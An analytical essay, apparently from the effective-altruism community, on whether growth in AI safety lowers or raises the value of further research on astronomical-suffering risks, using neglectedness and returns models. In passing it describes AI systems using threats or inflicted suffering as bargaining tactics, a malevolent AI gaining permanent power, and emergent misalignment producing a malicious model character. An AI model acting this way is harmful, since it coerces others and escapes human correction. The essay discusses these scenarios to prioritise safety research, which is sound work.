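# How the growth of mainstream AI safety should change the priorities of suffering-focused researchers

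## The decision facing suffering-focused researchers

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, large even compared with the suffering the future already seems likely to contain. They became a research subject in the 2010s within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or labour. The subject has stayed very small. *S-risks*, a profile from about 2022 by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, put the number of people working explicitly on it at fewer than 50 worldwide.

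Research on s-risks is now a small field beside several much larger ones. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and a central part of it, alignment, aims to make a system's goals match what its designers intend. AI governance deals with the laws, company rules and international agreements that constrain AI developers. Other researchers study how AI systems behave when many of them interact, or whether AI systems could have a welfare of their own. Most people in these fields are not trying to prevent astronomical suffering, but some of their work may prevent it anyway. A suffering-focused researcher, meaning one who prioritizes preventing suffering over other moral aims, therefore has to ask whether another year of work on s-risks is still as valuable as it was when almost nobody else worked on related problems.

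### What counts as a suffering risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the probability-weighted average across all possible futures. This average includes only suffering that intelligent life from Earth could have some control over, which excludes suffering in unreachable parts of the universe.

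An earlier definition of s-risks considered only scale, particularly the stakes of colonising space. The Center's researchers dropped it for two reasons. It included risks that were not a plausible practical priority even for people who put suffering first, which made s-risks in general look unimportant. It also put people off, because many readers took it to imply that someone ought to prevent even a near-utopian future, which the researchers had never meant. If humanity filled the galaxy with a near-utopia where people still had occasional headaches, those headaches might together exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, and the older definition would have made that future an s-risk. Under the present definition, the headaches do not qualify as long as much worse futures are likely enough to account for most of the expected suffering. If someone removed the worst risks, smaller ones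 would therefore come to count.

Not everyone has adopted the relative definition. The Center for Reducing Suffering, the other main organisation in the field, still describes s-risks by their astronomical scale, and 80,000 Hours compares them with all the suffering on Earth so far. The difference matters for probability estimates. 80,000 Hours thinks the future will very likely hold some suffering, potentially on very large scales, but guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction.

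S-risks also differ from existential risks, which threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently cut short its potential. A painless extinction is an existential risk but not an s-risk. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones is an s-risk, even though most of humanity's potential survives.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* bases the case for working on such risks on three premises. The first is that people should try to influence the long-term future and can do so predictably. The second is that reducing intense suffering is among the top moral priorities. The third is that the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes, since moving from a terrible future to a middling one prevents far more suffering than moving from a middling future to one with none.

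The moral premise varies in strength among suffering-focused views. On some, it takes a much larger amount of happiness to outweigh a given amount of suffering, and on the strictest, no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering. The premise about predictable influence is probably the hardest to defend, because small changes made today may have effects that nobody can foresee. DiGiovanni replies that some states of the world, once entered, last for a very long time. An AI that defeats its rivals and makes its own goals permanent might bring about such a state. Researchers then need to predict only which near-term events lead to such states and which of those states are prone to s-risks, though neither is easy.

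Four sources of s-risk recur in this literature. The first is conflict between AI systems, in which systems with different goals fail to compromise and cause suffering as a bargaining tactic, even though none of them wants it for its own sake. The second is malevolent control, in which a person or an AI that wants others to suffer, out of sadism or a desire for retribution, gains lasting power over advanced technology. The third is incidental suffering, in which an agent with great resources pursues some other goal in the most efficient way and makes many minds suffer as a side effect, much as demand for cheap meat led to factory farming. The fourth is a near miss, in which an AI's goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces great suffering, for instance because it cares about sentient minds but is mistaken about what makes them happy.

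DiGiovanni instead groups conflict, malevolence and near misses as "agential" risks. The typology also includes natural s-risks, which occur without any agent's intervention, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Whether anyone relieves that suffering depends mainly on what future civilisations care about, so the growth of AI research affects it less directly.

### The specialist groups and the argument from neglect

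Two organisations have s-risks as their main concern. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. Brian Tomasik, who writes on ethics and the far future from a suffering-focused standpoint, co-founded it, and it took its present name in 2020, according to the *Brian Tomasik* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. CLR is now an independent British charity. According to its *About us* page, it currently focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them.

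The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann formally set up in 2020, has a wider remit than CLR. Its *About us* page describes work on developing suffering-focused ethics and clarifying which practical priorities would best reduce suffering, especially s-risks. CRS researchers are wary of settling on whichever scenario is most salient, so they keep the programme open-ended. It has included studies of how political systems could encourage compromise. The growth of AI safety affects CLR more than CRS, because CLR's researchers work on the same kinds of systems as AI safety researchers, while few people enter AI safety to write moral philosophy about suffering.

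In 2016 the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that people who thought about the far future mostly pictured either extinction or utopia, and that optimism bias and the unpleasantness of the subject kept them from considering anything worse. It also argued that preventing extinction appeals to people's desire for themselves and their families to survive, whereas s-risks mostly threaten distant and unfamiliar minds. It added that no other organisation had made s-risks its main focus.

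The Center concluded from this neglect that one more researcher ought to achieve an unusual amount, because the easiest and most valuable projects should still be available when hardly anyone has worked on a problem. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only while the neglect lasts. DiGiovanni adds that even if the specialist groups stay small, s-risks may be less neglected than the number of specialists suggests. The best means of reducing s-risks may also serve some other end, in which case people with no interest in s-risks will do the work. For example, reducing political polarisation may well make s-risks less likely, and plenty of people already pursue it because they want governments to function better.

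### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually make this kind of comparison with a framework of three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Each factor is a ratio:

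- Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person (or per extra dollar).

Multiplying them gives

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person.

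"Share solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel, leaving the marginal value of one more researcher.

For example, suppose 50 people work on a problem, so one more increases resources by 2%. Suppose also that each 1% increase in resources solves 0.01% of the problem, and that solving 1% of the problem does 1,000 units of good. The extra person then does 1,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 20 units of good. If 500 people already worked on the problem, one more would increase resources by only 0.2% and do 2 units of good.

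The fall from 20 to 2 assumes that importance and tractability stay constant as the workforce grows. The equation is an identity that holds whatever the numbers are, so it cannot establish that growth lowers the value of an extra researcher. The assumption amounts to logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources produces the same amount of further progress. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats this as the most likely pattern because people take the best opportunities first, but allows that returns might increase at very small scales. A field of a few dozen people could conceivably be that small. For problems where returns do not diminish, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a more general factor for how existing work affects the value of additional work.

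Deciding whom to count is a harder problem for s-risks. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, by people trying to solve a problem, from indirect effort, by people who contribute while pursuing something else. For example, few scientists work specifically on preventing the causes of ageing, and general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and accounts for indirect effort under tractability, because doubling the direct effort will solve less where others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

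The method is consistent, but it can mislead a specialist group that looks at neglectedness alone. If AI safety grew a hundredfold while the number of people working directly on s-risks stayed the same, s-risks would look exactly as neglected as before. The growth would affect only tractability, which is typically the hardest of the three factors to estimate. It could lower or raise tractability, since outsiders may use up the good projects or may supply tools and findings that make the remaining ones easier.

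The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than the broad one it belongs to, as malaria does beside global health. Making advanced AI safe is by now a fairly crowded problem, but it includes neglected ones such as preventing AI systems from carrying out threats against each other. Either definition is legitimate, but it would be a mistake to combine the importance of the broad problem with the neglectedness of the narrow one.

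One reason to expect s-risks to stay somewhat neglected, however large the neighbouring fields become, is that most newcomers to AI safety do not share suffering-focused values. They will take up projects that reduce s-risks when those projects also serve their own aims, and will tend to pass over the others. In general, someone who cares about an outcome several times more than the average person should expect working on it to do several times more good, by their own values, because others will have left good opportunities.

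### Crowding-in and the choices open to a specialist group

In economics and philanthropy, a government or foundation crowds in money when its spending attracts spending by others, for example when a public grant persuades private investors to back the same project. From here on, "crowding-in" means the arrival of many new people and much new money in the larger fields around s-risk research, whoever caused it. The specialist groups may have caused a little of it, but the cause matters less for deciding what to do next than what the newcomers work on.

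A specialist group can continue as before when newcomers crowd into its field. This makes sense, even after a very large change in the field, if the newcomers' work does a different job or makes the group's own work more useful.

It can also leave the topic and move its people and money to another source of s-risk, or to some other way of reducing suffering. Gloor's *Our Mission* reproduces CLR's former mission statement, from its years as the Foundational Research Institute. The statement said that if further investigation seemed unlikely to change the institute's view of the best paths to impact, it would end its research and spend all its remaining funds on carrying out its recommendations. Crowding-in is a different reason to stop, because it means somebody else will do the research. The risk is stopping too early, since in a field this small the departure of three or four people can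 end a line of work.

A third option is to specialise further, in a part of the problem that the larger field is unlikely to work on. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did this in 2026, when it narrowed its experimental work on the personality traits of AI models to malevolent traits (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). But the narrower the topic, the more its value depends on whether one account of how an s-risk would come about is correct.

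Finally, a group can try to influence the larger field by persuading its members to take s-risks into account or by giving them methods they can use. In 2016, when far fewer people worked on extinction risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk was already urging close cooperation with them. As the larger field grows, the same advice can redirect more people, but more groups compete for their attention.

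## Counting outside effort and estimating how far returns have fallen

To choose sensibly between these options, a specialist group needs to estimate how much outside effort now goes into problems like its own and how much less good an extra specialist does as a result. Both estimates are rough, but they can still rule out some conclusions.

### People and money in 2025 and 2026

The figure of fewer than 50 people working explicitly on s-risks is four years old. 80,000 Hours published it on 16 September 2022. The finances of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are the best available guide to what has happened since. The Charity Commission's *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, an entry in the official register for England and Wales, lists 17 employees and spending of £2.36 million in 2024, up from £1.72 million in 2022. Over the same two years, CLR's income fell from £3.38 million to £2.31 million.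 CLR's *2025 Budget* set expenses at £1.50 million, about 29% below the median figure in its *CLR Budget 2024* when depreciation is excluded from both. Neither budget includes CLR's grantmaking fund.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sought $400,000 for 2026 in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). This was the amount it still needed to reach its target budget, not the full cost of running CLR for a year. The money was meant to pay for one to three researchers to run experiments, one to do conceptual work, a community coordinator and some computing, while keeping twelve months of reserves. A successful appeal would therefore add three to five people, an increase of at least 6% in a field of fewer than 50.

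AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Three years earlier they had about 400. These figures miss many academics and company researchers who do safety work under another name. They also include about five people at CLR and some people at broad policy institutes who spend most of their time on other subjects. The figures probably leave out more people than they wrongly include, so the true total could plausibly be a few thousand by late 2026. Training fellowships may produce another 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, though many may not find research jobs.

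Money has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, lists what the main grantmakers each gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

The 2026 total is probably too high as a measure of spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, some money appears twice because one funder gives through another, and several entries are guesses. But the bulletin covers only grantmakers, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

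Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is one of the smaller entries but matters more for s-risks than its size suggests, because it concentrates its AI grants on preventing misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. According to Manifund, it gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million across all its areas in 2026. CLR's 2025 budget was roughly $2 million. So even the outside money closest to s-risks may be many times what the specialist groups spend.

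Little of this growth had reached the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) by 2025. *Transparency* (CLR, 2026) lists Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among CLR's funders, and all three are also large funders of mainstream AI safety. Yet CLR's income fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, while the AI safety workforce was partway through almost tripling.

### What these counts can and cannot measure

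Effective altruists use "neglected" in at least three ways, as Oesterheld pointed out in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017). They may mean that extra resources would allow more promising projects to go ahead, that they care about a cause much more than the rest of society does, or that few people or dollars currently go to the problem. Oesterheld thinks only the first matters in itself. The other two are easier to measure, but they are useful only insofar as they predict the first.

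The growth of AI safety has led the two proxies to suggest different conclusions about s-risks, and neither shows whether good projects remain. Many more people now do work that could reduce s-risks, so a researcher who looks only at headcount might conclude that the field has filled up. But suffering-focused researchers still care about s-risks much more than almost anyone else does, and judging by that difference in values alone, it might seem that nothing has changed.

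Inferring from a small headcount that one more person would be highly valuable requires an assumption about how returns diminish. Oesterheld argues that this inference is difficult because the curves for different causes can differ considerably in scale and shape. Fifty people might do nearly all the useful work on a small problem but barely start on a large one.

Oesterheld also warns that a cause's scope is hard to settle, and that expected future effort matters as well as past effort. For s-risks, the count is fewer than 50 if it covers only explicit work on them and more than a thousand if it covers all of AI safety, and neither boundary seems right. 80,000 Hours thinks only some of the AI work it recommends is directly relevant to s-risks, mainly work on how AI systems interact and on preventing design mistakes from leading to extremely bad outcomes.

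It is more useful to count part of the larger field. Let the overlap share be the fraction of its effort that does the same job as specialist work on a given s-risk. Relevant effort is then specialist effort plus the larger field's effort multiplied by the overlap share:

relevant effort = specialists + (overlap share × larger field).

This still requires judgement about where to draw the boundary, but it turns an all-or-nothing choice into a number that people can argue about and makes the effect of being wrong easy to calculate.

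### The case for logarithmic returns

Estimating marginal value from the amount of relevant effort requires a returns curve. Cotton-Barratt has proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many disparate problems, such as a research field or a set of related policy campaigns. He argues that, over a reasonable range, total progress in such an area grows with the logarithm of the resources put in. He calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

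He starts from the fact that projects differ enormously in how much labour they take. Suppose a field has thirty possible projects of roughly equal value. Ten of them take one person-month each, ten take ten person-months each, and ten take a hundred. If researchers do the smallest projects first, they finish ten after 10 person-months, twenty after 110 and thirty after 1,110. Each increase of about tenfold in total labour completes another ten projects, so the number completed grows roughly logarithmically with labour. The argument still works if benefits vary too, as long as they vary less widely than the labour required.

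The evidence comes mostly from fields where resources grew exponentially. If returns are logarithmic, such a field should progress at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who claimed in 1978 that science produced "first-rate" discoveries at a constant rate while its resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has also stayed roughly flat despite exponentially rising resources, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. Quality of life also seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

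I would not put too much weight on these examples for s-risks, because they concern large areas with countable outputs. Nobody can count averted s-risks, and a publication count would be a poor substitute.

 Cotton-Barratt's own cautions point the same way.

Cotton-Barratt expects the theory to fail at the very start and the very end of a field's life. Returns may be higher than logarithmic while a field is young, and lower once it is nearly exhausted. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in nascent ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that it is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress, but s-risk research is young enough that it is worth trying both curves.

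### A worked example

Under logarithmic returns, the total good done on a problem is

V = k ln R + c,

where R is relevant effort, k reflects how much good a given proportional increase in effort does, and c is a constant. The marginal value of one more unit of effort is the derivative of V with respect to R, which is k ÷ R. Marginal value is therefore proportional to 1 divided by relevant effort. If relevant effort doubles and k stays the same, one more specialist does half as much good as before.

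These numbers are illustrative, though not far from the real counts. Suppose there are 40 specialists and the larger field grows from 1,000 people to 3,000. With an overlap share of 5%, the larger field at first contributes the equivalent of 50 specialists, so relevant effort is 90. After the growth it contributes 150, and relevant effort is 190. The marginal value of a specialist therefore falls to 90 ÷ 190, or about 47%, of what it was.

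Under square-root returns, V is proportional to √R and marginal value is proportional to 1 ÷ √R. The same growth then reduces marginal value by 31%, to √(90 ÷ 190), or 69%, of its earlier level. The table shows both calculations for a much smaller overlap share and for the case where everyone in the larger field counts.

| Overlap share | Relevant effort before | Relevant effort after | Fall in marginal value, logarithmic | Fall in marginal value, square-root |
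|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 55 | 18% | 10% |
| 5% | 90 | 190 | 53% | 31% |
| 100% | 1,040 | 3,040 | 66% | 42% |

Under logarithmic returns, a tripling of the larger field reduces marginal value by at most two-thirds, however large the overlap. An overlap share of 5% already produces most of that fall. Raising the share from 0.5% to 5% adds 35 percentage points to the fall, while raising it from 5% to 100% adds only 13. A group that is confident its overlap share exceeds 5% therefore gains little from refining its estimate, but if the share may be lower, a more accurate estimate is worth some trouble.

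However, a group choosing between topics should compare their current marginal values rather than how far those values have fallen. If k is the same for two topics, a new specialist does about three and a half times as much good where relevant effort is 55 as where it is 190. Part of this gap existed before the larger field grew, because the topic with more overlap was already more crowded.

At least one funder has assumed that returns diminish more slowly than the square-root curve implies. Both curves belong to a family in which marginal value is proportional to 1 ÷ R^η, with η equal to 1 for logarithmic returns and 0.5 for square-root returns. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy tended to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell.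 With that value, marginal value falls by only 24% in the 5% case. GiveWell works mostly in global health, which is a weak guide to s-risk research, so a fall of about 30% to 50% seems more reasonable. The overlap share affects the estimate at least as much as the choice of curve does.

A funder can do the same calculation in dollars, and will usually get a larger fall. Suppose the specialist groups together spend $3 million a year, and the larger field's spending matches Manifund's totals of $566 million and $1.85 billion. With a 5% overlap share, relevant spending rises from about $31 million to $96 million, and the marginal value of a dollar falls by 67% under logarithmic returns. With a 0.5% share it falls by 52%, compared with 18% for a researcher in the earlier example, because specialist groups make up a much smaller share of the money than of the people. But much of the 2026 money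 is still only planned, and a grant doesn't use up good projects until someone is hired with it. The funder's figure is therefore better read as a forecast than as an estimate of current returns.

### Estimating the overlap share

The overlap share is the least reliable number in the calculation. Researchers can estimate it by identifying which of the larger field's projects a specialist would otherwise have wanted to do, or by starting from how organisations describe their work. Of about 620 technical staff at AI safety organisations in 2025, only 11 worked at groups whose main subject was multi-agent alignment, the study of how to align several interacting AI systems. That is just under 2% of technical staff and 1% of the whole workforce.

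For conflict between AI systems, 1% is a reasonable starting point. It could be too low, because some researchers at large companies and universities study interactions between AI systems without belonging to a group devoted to them. It could also be too high, because much multi-agent research has little to do with the threats and failed bargains that worry s-risk researchers.

The specialist count must cover the same problem as the overlap share. If only 10 of the 40 specialists work on conflict and the overlap share is 1%, relevant effort rises from 20 to 40 as the larger field triples, and marginal value falls by 50%. Counting all 40 specialists would wrongly show effort rising from 50 to 70 and marginal value falling by only 29%. A given amount of outside work changes returns more when a topic has fewer specialists.

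Overlap can also differ greatly between two lines of work in one organisation. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) collaborated on the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour takes on a generally malicious character. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have since published follow-up work. According to CLR, it then led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for steering what a model generalises from its training, and Anthropic worked on the same technique at about the same time. At least part of the two teams' work on inoculation prompting therefore overlapped.

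CLR's other main project in 2025 was to draft proposals for AI companies on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever the outcome would otherwise have been. CLR planned to ask other s-risk specialists, a neighbouring research community and contacts at AI companies for comments on the proposals. The overlap share for this topic looks very low. An average overlap share across CLR's work would be too low for its experiments on models and too high for its work on bargaining.

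Groups in related fields need the same scrutiny. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million, nearly ten times CLR's appeal, to work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights, space governance and field-building on these issues. Preventing coups could keep malevolent people from gaining lasting power, so some of that money plausibly serves the same purpose as specialist work. An estimate of outside effort should therefore include some of it but not all, even though Forethought does not describe itself as an s-risk organisation. Outside work on the same subjects does not necessarily leave less for specialists to do, and it can make their work more valuable.

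### Set-up costs

The formula implies that the fewer people work in a field, the more one extra person achieves. If nobody works in it, the marginal value is infinite, which is plainly wrong. Šimčikas argued in *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) that a new cause needs groundwork that people in an established cause have already done. The examples, which hardly anyone works on, were baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes. Newcomers to such a cause have to build up knowledge from scratch, usually in a new organisation where everyone is a beginner, and then persuade donors to care about a problem they have never heard of.

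These costs can make returns rise before they fall. Suppose a new topic takes three researcher-years of groundwork before anyone produces a useful result. A one-year fellowship would produce no useful result by itself, while a team of five working for two years would have seven researcher-years left after the groundwork. A commenter on the post suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of the size a group plans to make, which deals with this problem better than measuring it for one more person or dollar.

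For established s-risk topics, specialists have already done much of the groundwork. CLR has done research for more than a decade and ran its fifth summer fellowship in 2025, so a new researcher has mentors and something to read. But a small field can lose this advantage quickly. After staff departures in 2024 and 2025, CLR kept up only the essential parts of its community work. A field that shrinks from ten people to three may become less productive per person, even though the formula implies it would become more productive.

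The effort needed to start work on a new topic matters most to a group that responds to crowding-in by moving to a narrower one. Under the formula, one more person is worth ten times as much on a topic with two people as on one with twenty, but that is not a sound basis for planning. Skills from the larger field may reduce the effort, but more for some topics than others. When another commenter suggested that animal advocates could reuse their existing expertise, Šimčikas agreed only in part, because corporate campaigns need public-facing companies and customers who care about animals, and the baitfish trade has neither. Similarly, experience running experiments on language models transfers well to studying malicious AI characters but much less well to moral philosophy.

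### Whether the smaller cause has the higher marginal value

Even if returns diminish within every cause, an extra person won't necessarily do more good in the smaller of two causes. Suppose 1,000 people work on one problem and 50 on another, both with logarithmic returns, so that an extra person adds about k/n units of good when n people already work on the problem. If k is 2,000 for the large problem and 100 for the small one, an extra person adds about 2 units on either. We should expect roughly this result when donors are well informed and share the same values, because they keep moving money to wherever it does the most good until the differences disappear. Some causes would then be small because they had less to offer from the start.

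Most funders of AI safety do not share suffering-focused values, so the small size of the s-risk field is only weak evidence that its opportunities are poor. The behaviour of sympathetic funders is more informative. Macroscopic supports CLR and gave away about fifteen times CLR's annual budget in 2025, yet CLR remains small. A shortage of suitable researchers or CLR's changes of leadership could explain this. Macroscopic may also have seen better uses for its money, so a suffering-focused donor would do well to ask before assuming that CLR is a good use of funds just because it is neglected.

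In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi questions whether effective altruists should assume diminishing returns and low-hanging fruit, particularly when they aim to change large institutions. A bill that falls just short of a majority still fails. Some work on s-risks is similar. If an AI company nearly adopts a safeguard against catastrophic threats but then leaves it out, the work behind it may have prevented no suffering.

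Uncertainty about how hard a problem is weakens this objection. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty should also often be roughly logarithmic. Suppose a problem is as likely to need 10 to 100 researcher-years as 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same chance of success, even though the work yields no benefit until the problem is solved. The objection is still strong when a group knows roughly how much work is left, for example when one more company or one more vote would complete an agreement.

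The decision about crowding-in depends less on comparing causes than on comparing one cause before and after the larger field grew. That comparison is safer because it holds the problem fixed, but it still assumes that k has not changed. The assumption is doubtful when many people enter AI safety because AI has become more capable. The same progress may have made s-risks more likely, or let specialists act on them sooner. Under logarithmic returns, k would have to slightly more than double to cancel the fall in marginal value in the 5% case, and rise by 22% in the 0.5% case.

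## Testing whether outside work replaces specialist work or makes it more valuable

The formula for relevant effort counts outside work as a fraction of the same amount of specialist work. Under this formula, growth in AI safety always lowers the value of an extra specialist, and only the size of the drop is uncertain. But a larger AI safety field might also produce things that specialists need, which would make an extra specialist more valuable.

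Let S be the amount of specialist work on a given s-risk, M the amount of mainstream work in the larger field, and V the good that the two do together. The marginal value of specialist work is then ∂V/∂S. Mainstream work is a substitute for specialist work if an increase in M lowers this marginal value (∂²V/∂S∂M < 0), and a complement if an increase in M raises it (∂²V/∂S∂M > 0).

This test only helps a suffering-focused group decide where its next researcher should go. It doesn't measure whether outside work does any good. Mainstream researchers who do a specialist's job well reduce s-risks and also make the specialist less necessary, which the group should welcome.

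### Two cases with opposite answers

The logarithmic formula used earlier is the simplest case in which outside work replaces specialist work. With t as the overlap share, V = ln(S + tM), and the cross-derivative, −t ÷ (S + tM)², is negative whenever there is any overlap.

Suppose instead that V = S^0.3 × M^0.3. If either kind of work is missing, the other achieves nothing. The marginal value of specialist work is 0.3 × S^−0.7 × M^0.3, which grows with M. Tripling M multiplies that value by 3^0.3, or about 1.39, so an extra specialist does about 39% more good.

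Returns to specialist work still diminish in this second case. If the number of specialists doubles while the larger field stays the same size, the marginal value of another specialist falls by 38%. If the number of specialists doubles while the larger field triples, it falls by 14%. So a group could be right that AI safety's growth has made its work more valuable and still hire too many people in response.

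Outside work can also do part of the specialists' job while making the rest of it more useful. Take the earlier example, in which the larger field triples, and suppose that k, the good done by a given proportional increase in effort, grows in proportion to M^0.3. With an overlap share of 5%, the marginal value of a specialist then falls by 34% rather than 53%. With an overlap share of 0.5%, it rises by 14% instead of falling by 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same growth could make a specialist less valuable on one topic and more valuable on another.

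### A general rule

Both kinds of case belong to a family that economists call constant-elasticity functions:

V = [aS^r + (1 − a)M^r]^(h/r).

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the relative weight of specialist work. Doubling both kinds of work multiplies V by 2^h, so returns to scale diminish if h is below 1. The parameter r measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At its maximum of 1, a unit of outside work always replaces a fixed amount of specialist work. As r falls, replacement becomes harder, and when r is very negative, progress depends almost entirely on whichever kind of work is scarcer.

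Differentiating with respect to S and then M gives

∂²V/∂S∂M = h(h − r) × a(1 − a) × S^(r−1) × M^(r−1) × [aS^r + (1 − a)M^r]^(h/r − 2).

If h is positive, every factor except (h − r) is positive. Outside work therefore complements specialist work if h exceeds r and substitutes for it if r exceeds h.

Extra outside work leaves less progress for specialists to add, especially when returns diminish quickly (low h). But it also makes specialist work scarcer relative to outside work, which raises the value of specialist work more when the two are hard to substitute for each other (low r). Outside work is a complement when the scarcity effect is larger.

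The table shows how the marginal value of specialist work changes when M triples, if h is 0.6 and both kinds of work have equal weights and equal starting amounts.

| r | How easily outside work replaces specialist work | Change in marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At a fixed rate, without limit | −24% |
| 0.8 | Easily | −12% |
| 0.6 | Fairly easily | None |
| 0.3 | With some difficulty | +20% |
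| Close to 0 | With difficulty (the S^0.3 × M^0.3 case) | +39% |
| −1 | Hardly at all | +91% |

The threshold depends on how quickly returns diminish for the two kinds of work together. Logarithmic returns correspond to h approaching 0, so outside work is a complement only if r is negative. Under square-root returns, any r below 0.5 is enough. A group that assumes logarithmic returns when it estimates how crowded its field is should therefore be slower to claim that outside work complements its own, because each kind of work must be quite hard to do without, not just different from the other.

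At the other extreme, if h exceeds 1, outside work is always a complement, because r is never above 1. In a critique of how effective altruists use neglectedness, Feng argues that such increasing returns are common where projects help one another. Feng's main example is solar power, which attracts enormous investment but produces only about 7% of the world's electricity. Further investment cuts costs and encourages spending on storage and grid connections, which makes earlier investment more useful. Feng expects diminishing returns mainly where benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets against malaria.

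Solar power is a weak guide to s-risk research because manufacturers learn from making the same panel millions of times, and researchers rarely repeat anything so exactly. Nobody has estimated h or r for any s-risk topic. The rule is still useful because it shows what a group has to believe to claim that its work has become more valuable.

### Questions a researcher can answer

A researcher cannot observe r directly, but can ask how particular tasks depend on each other. The most obvious question is whether the larger field would do a given task anyway, and how soon. If an AI company would publish the same result three months later, a specialist who publishes it first has gained three months. Inoculation prompting, for example, would probably have appeared soon even without the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), because Anthropic was working on it too. Published research agendas, funders' calls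 for proposals and job advertisements give some indication of what others will do. Commercial incentives may be a better guide, since a company will usually fix a fault that annoys its customers.

It also matters whether the larger field's work can reduce s-risks without specialist input. Suppose mainstream researchers find a way to make an AI system reliably follow a written policy. This does little about s-risks from threats until somebody writes a good policy for responding to threats. That policy is also of little use without a system that will follow it, so the two kinds of work are complements. By contrast, a method that removes sadistic tendencies from a model would reduce s-risks even without any specialist work. Specialists can reasonably run this check by imagining that they have all left the field, as long as they don't overestimate how much would be lost.

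The larger field may also supply tools, models or access that specialists lack. A small group cannot train a frontier model, but it can run experiments on one that a company makes available. It can also send a proposal to a company's safety team, and a larger team is more likely to include somebody with time to read it. This support makes specialist work more valuable only if a lack of it was holding the work back. Better access to models, for example, will not help a specialist group much if it has nobody free to run experiments. Feng similarly notes that a well-funded area may still lack people with the right skills, in which case more funding achieves little.

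Outside work will often affect tasks within one topic differently, so it is better to test each task separately. The effect can also change over time. For example, the larger field's models and audience probably made CLR's contribution to the first paper on emergent misalignment more valuable. But once larger teams had taken up the subject, another similar experiment from CLR was more likely to duplicate their work.

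### Would researchers who cared only about s-risks do different work?

The questions above assume that specialists and mainstream researchers would choose different projects. But in an EA Forum discussion about whether AI safety was still neglected, one commenter claimed that if safety researchers cared exclusively about s-risks, their output would look "substantially the same" as it does today. If the commenter is right, the overlap share for technical work is close to 100%, and most of what a technical s-risk group does substitutes for work others are already doing.

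A similar disagreement came up in an earlier thread, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, which MichaelStJules started in October 2021. Steven Byrnes, posting as steve2152, was the main defender of mainstream work there. Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, declared a conflict of interest because he works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

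Byrnes defined the field by its aim of preventing catastrophic accidents with AGI. This includes asking whether anyone should try to give an AI the full range of human values and how to do it, testing systems before release, and working out what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer. An s-risk specialist would want much of this work, since a small error in an AI's goals is one way a near miss could occur.

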